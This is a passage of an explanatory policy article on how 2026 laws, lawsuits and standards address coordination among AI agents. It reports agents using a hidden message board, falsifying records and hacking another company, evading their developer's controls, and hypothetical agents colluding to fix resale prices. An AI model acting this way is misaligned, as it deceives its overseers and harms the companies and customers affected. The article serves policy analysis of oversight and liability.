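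Narrower controls seem easier to justify. A payment company could limit how much an agent spends without its owner's approval. A cloud host could require a verified customer behind any very large group of agents. A model provider could wait to investigate until another company reported a specific problem. These steps would make it harder for a large group of agents to act on private conversations, though they would not reveal a conversation between two agents.

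### What the law reaches in late 2026

Competition law covers agreements between firms, including some made through shared pricing software. Newer AI laws deal mainly with dangerous models and high-risk uses, and address communication between agents in only a few places.

The **EU AI Act** will require AI systems in high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, to be able to log events automatically. Companies that use these systems will have to keep any logs they control for at least six months. These requirements will not cover an agent that buys bicycle brakes, because that is not a high-risk use.

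The Act also requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply, and it lists a tendency to collude with other AI systems among the model traits that can contribute to such risks. This is probably the closest any of these rules comes to addressing coordination between agents. But the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is uncertain how far it would apply to a purely internal model like the one behind most of the July attack.

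**California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act**, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. OpenAI has published a governance framework that describes how, in its view, its practices fit this law and the European code.

Whether a secret message board counts as an incident depends on the definition. It covers loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, which did not happen in July. It also covers a model using deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The July agents falsified records and broke into another company, so a regulator could argue that their conduct qualified. The first note on the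 package server in May, which asked for a missing file, almost certainly did not qualify.

**The federal FRONTIER Act** is still a proposal. Two members of the House introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would set national standards for transparency, independent audits, risk assessments and the reporting of serious safety incidents, with heavier duties for larger developers. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

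Audits might find a board like OpenAI's before it did any harm, if the auditors looked at internal training. A duty to report incidents would help later, and only if unauthorised communication counted as an incident. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October is more explicit, since it would have developers report any loss of control over autonomous agents. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, senators left for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package.

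### Who pays for what agents do

California is testing whether older law makes a developer responsible for its agents' acts. On 16 November 2026 the state sued OpenAI, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance and seeking a court order and monetary damages. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

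California argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). Under this theory, the state does not have to show that any agent intended harm. A court can instead examine what the company's staff knew and did, which is easier to determine than an agent's intent. The court has not yet ruled on any of these claims.

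A Senate bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would add a similar idea to the main federal law on hacking. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and did not take reasonable precautions. The bill would apply regardless of how many agents took part in the hacking, but it would not cover agents that fixed prices without hacking anything.

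Liability works best when one company runs all the agents. If 50 owners' agents each contribute a small, harmless-looking step to a fraud, a victim may struggle to show which owner caused the loss or what any of them should have foreseen. Identifiers and logs would help show who caused the loss, but not what the owners should have foreseen.

### Standards and the remaining gap

Standards for agents are at an early stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on agent standards in February 2026, and its cybersecurity centre has been working on how organisations should identify agents and control their access. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two House members announced in September, would have NIST write guidelines on tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring their actions, WLRN reports. Such guidelines could give cloud and payment companies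 a common format for identifiers, but they normally bind nobody unless a law or contract refers to them. The agreement on responsible development that major AI companies signed at the White House is also nonbinding, according to NPR.

Some coordination could escape all of these measures. In one hypothetical case, two hundred hobbyists' agents meet on an encrypted messaging service and learn to buy up scarce bicycle parts and resell them at a higher price. No frontier developer has lost control of a model, nobody has hacked anything, and the agents are not working in a high-risk field. The owners never spoke to each other, so a competition authority would first have to show that the agents' understanding counts as an agreement between their owners. The AI laws do not require the owners to register their agents or keep the messages, and the messaging service has no duty to report suspicious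 patterns in its metadata. A model provider or payment company that noticed the coordination could close accounts under its own terms, but none of these measures specifically requires it to look for such activity.
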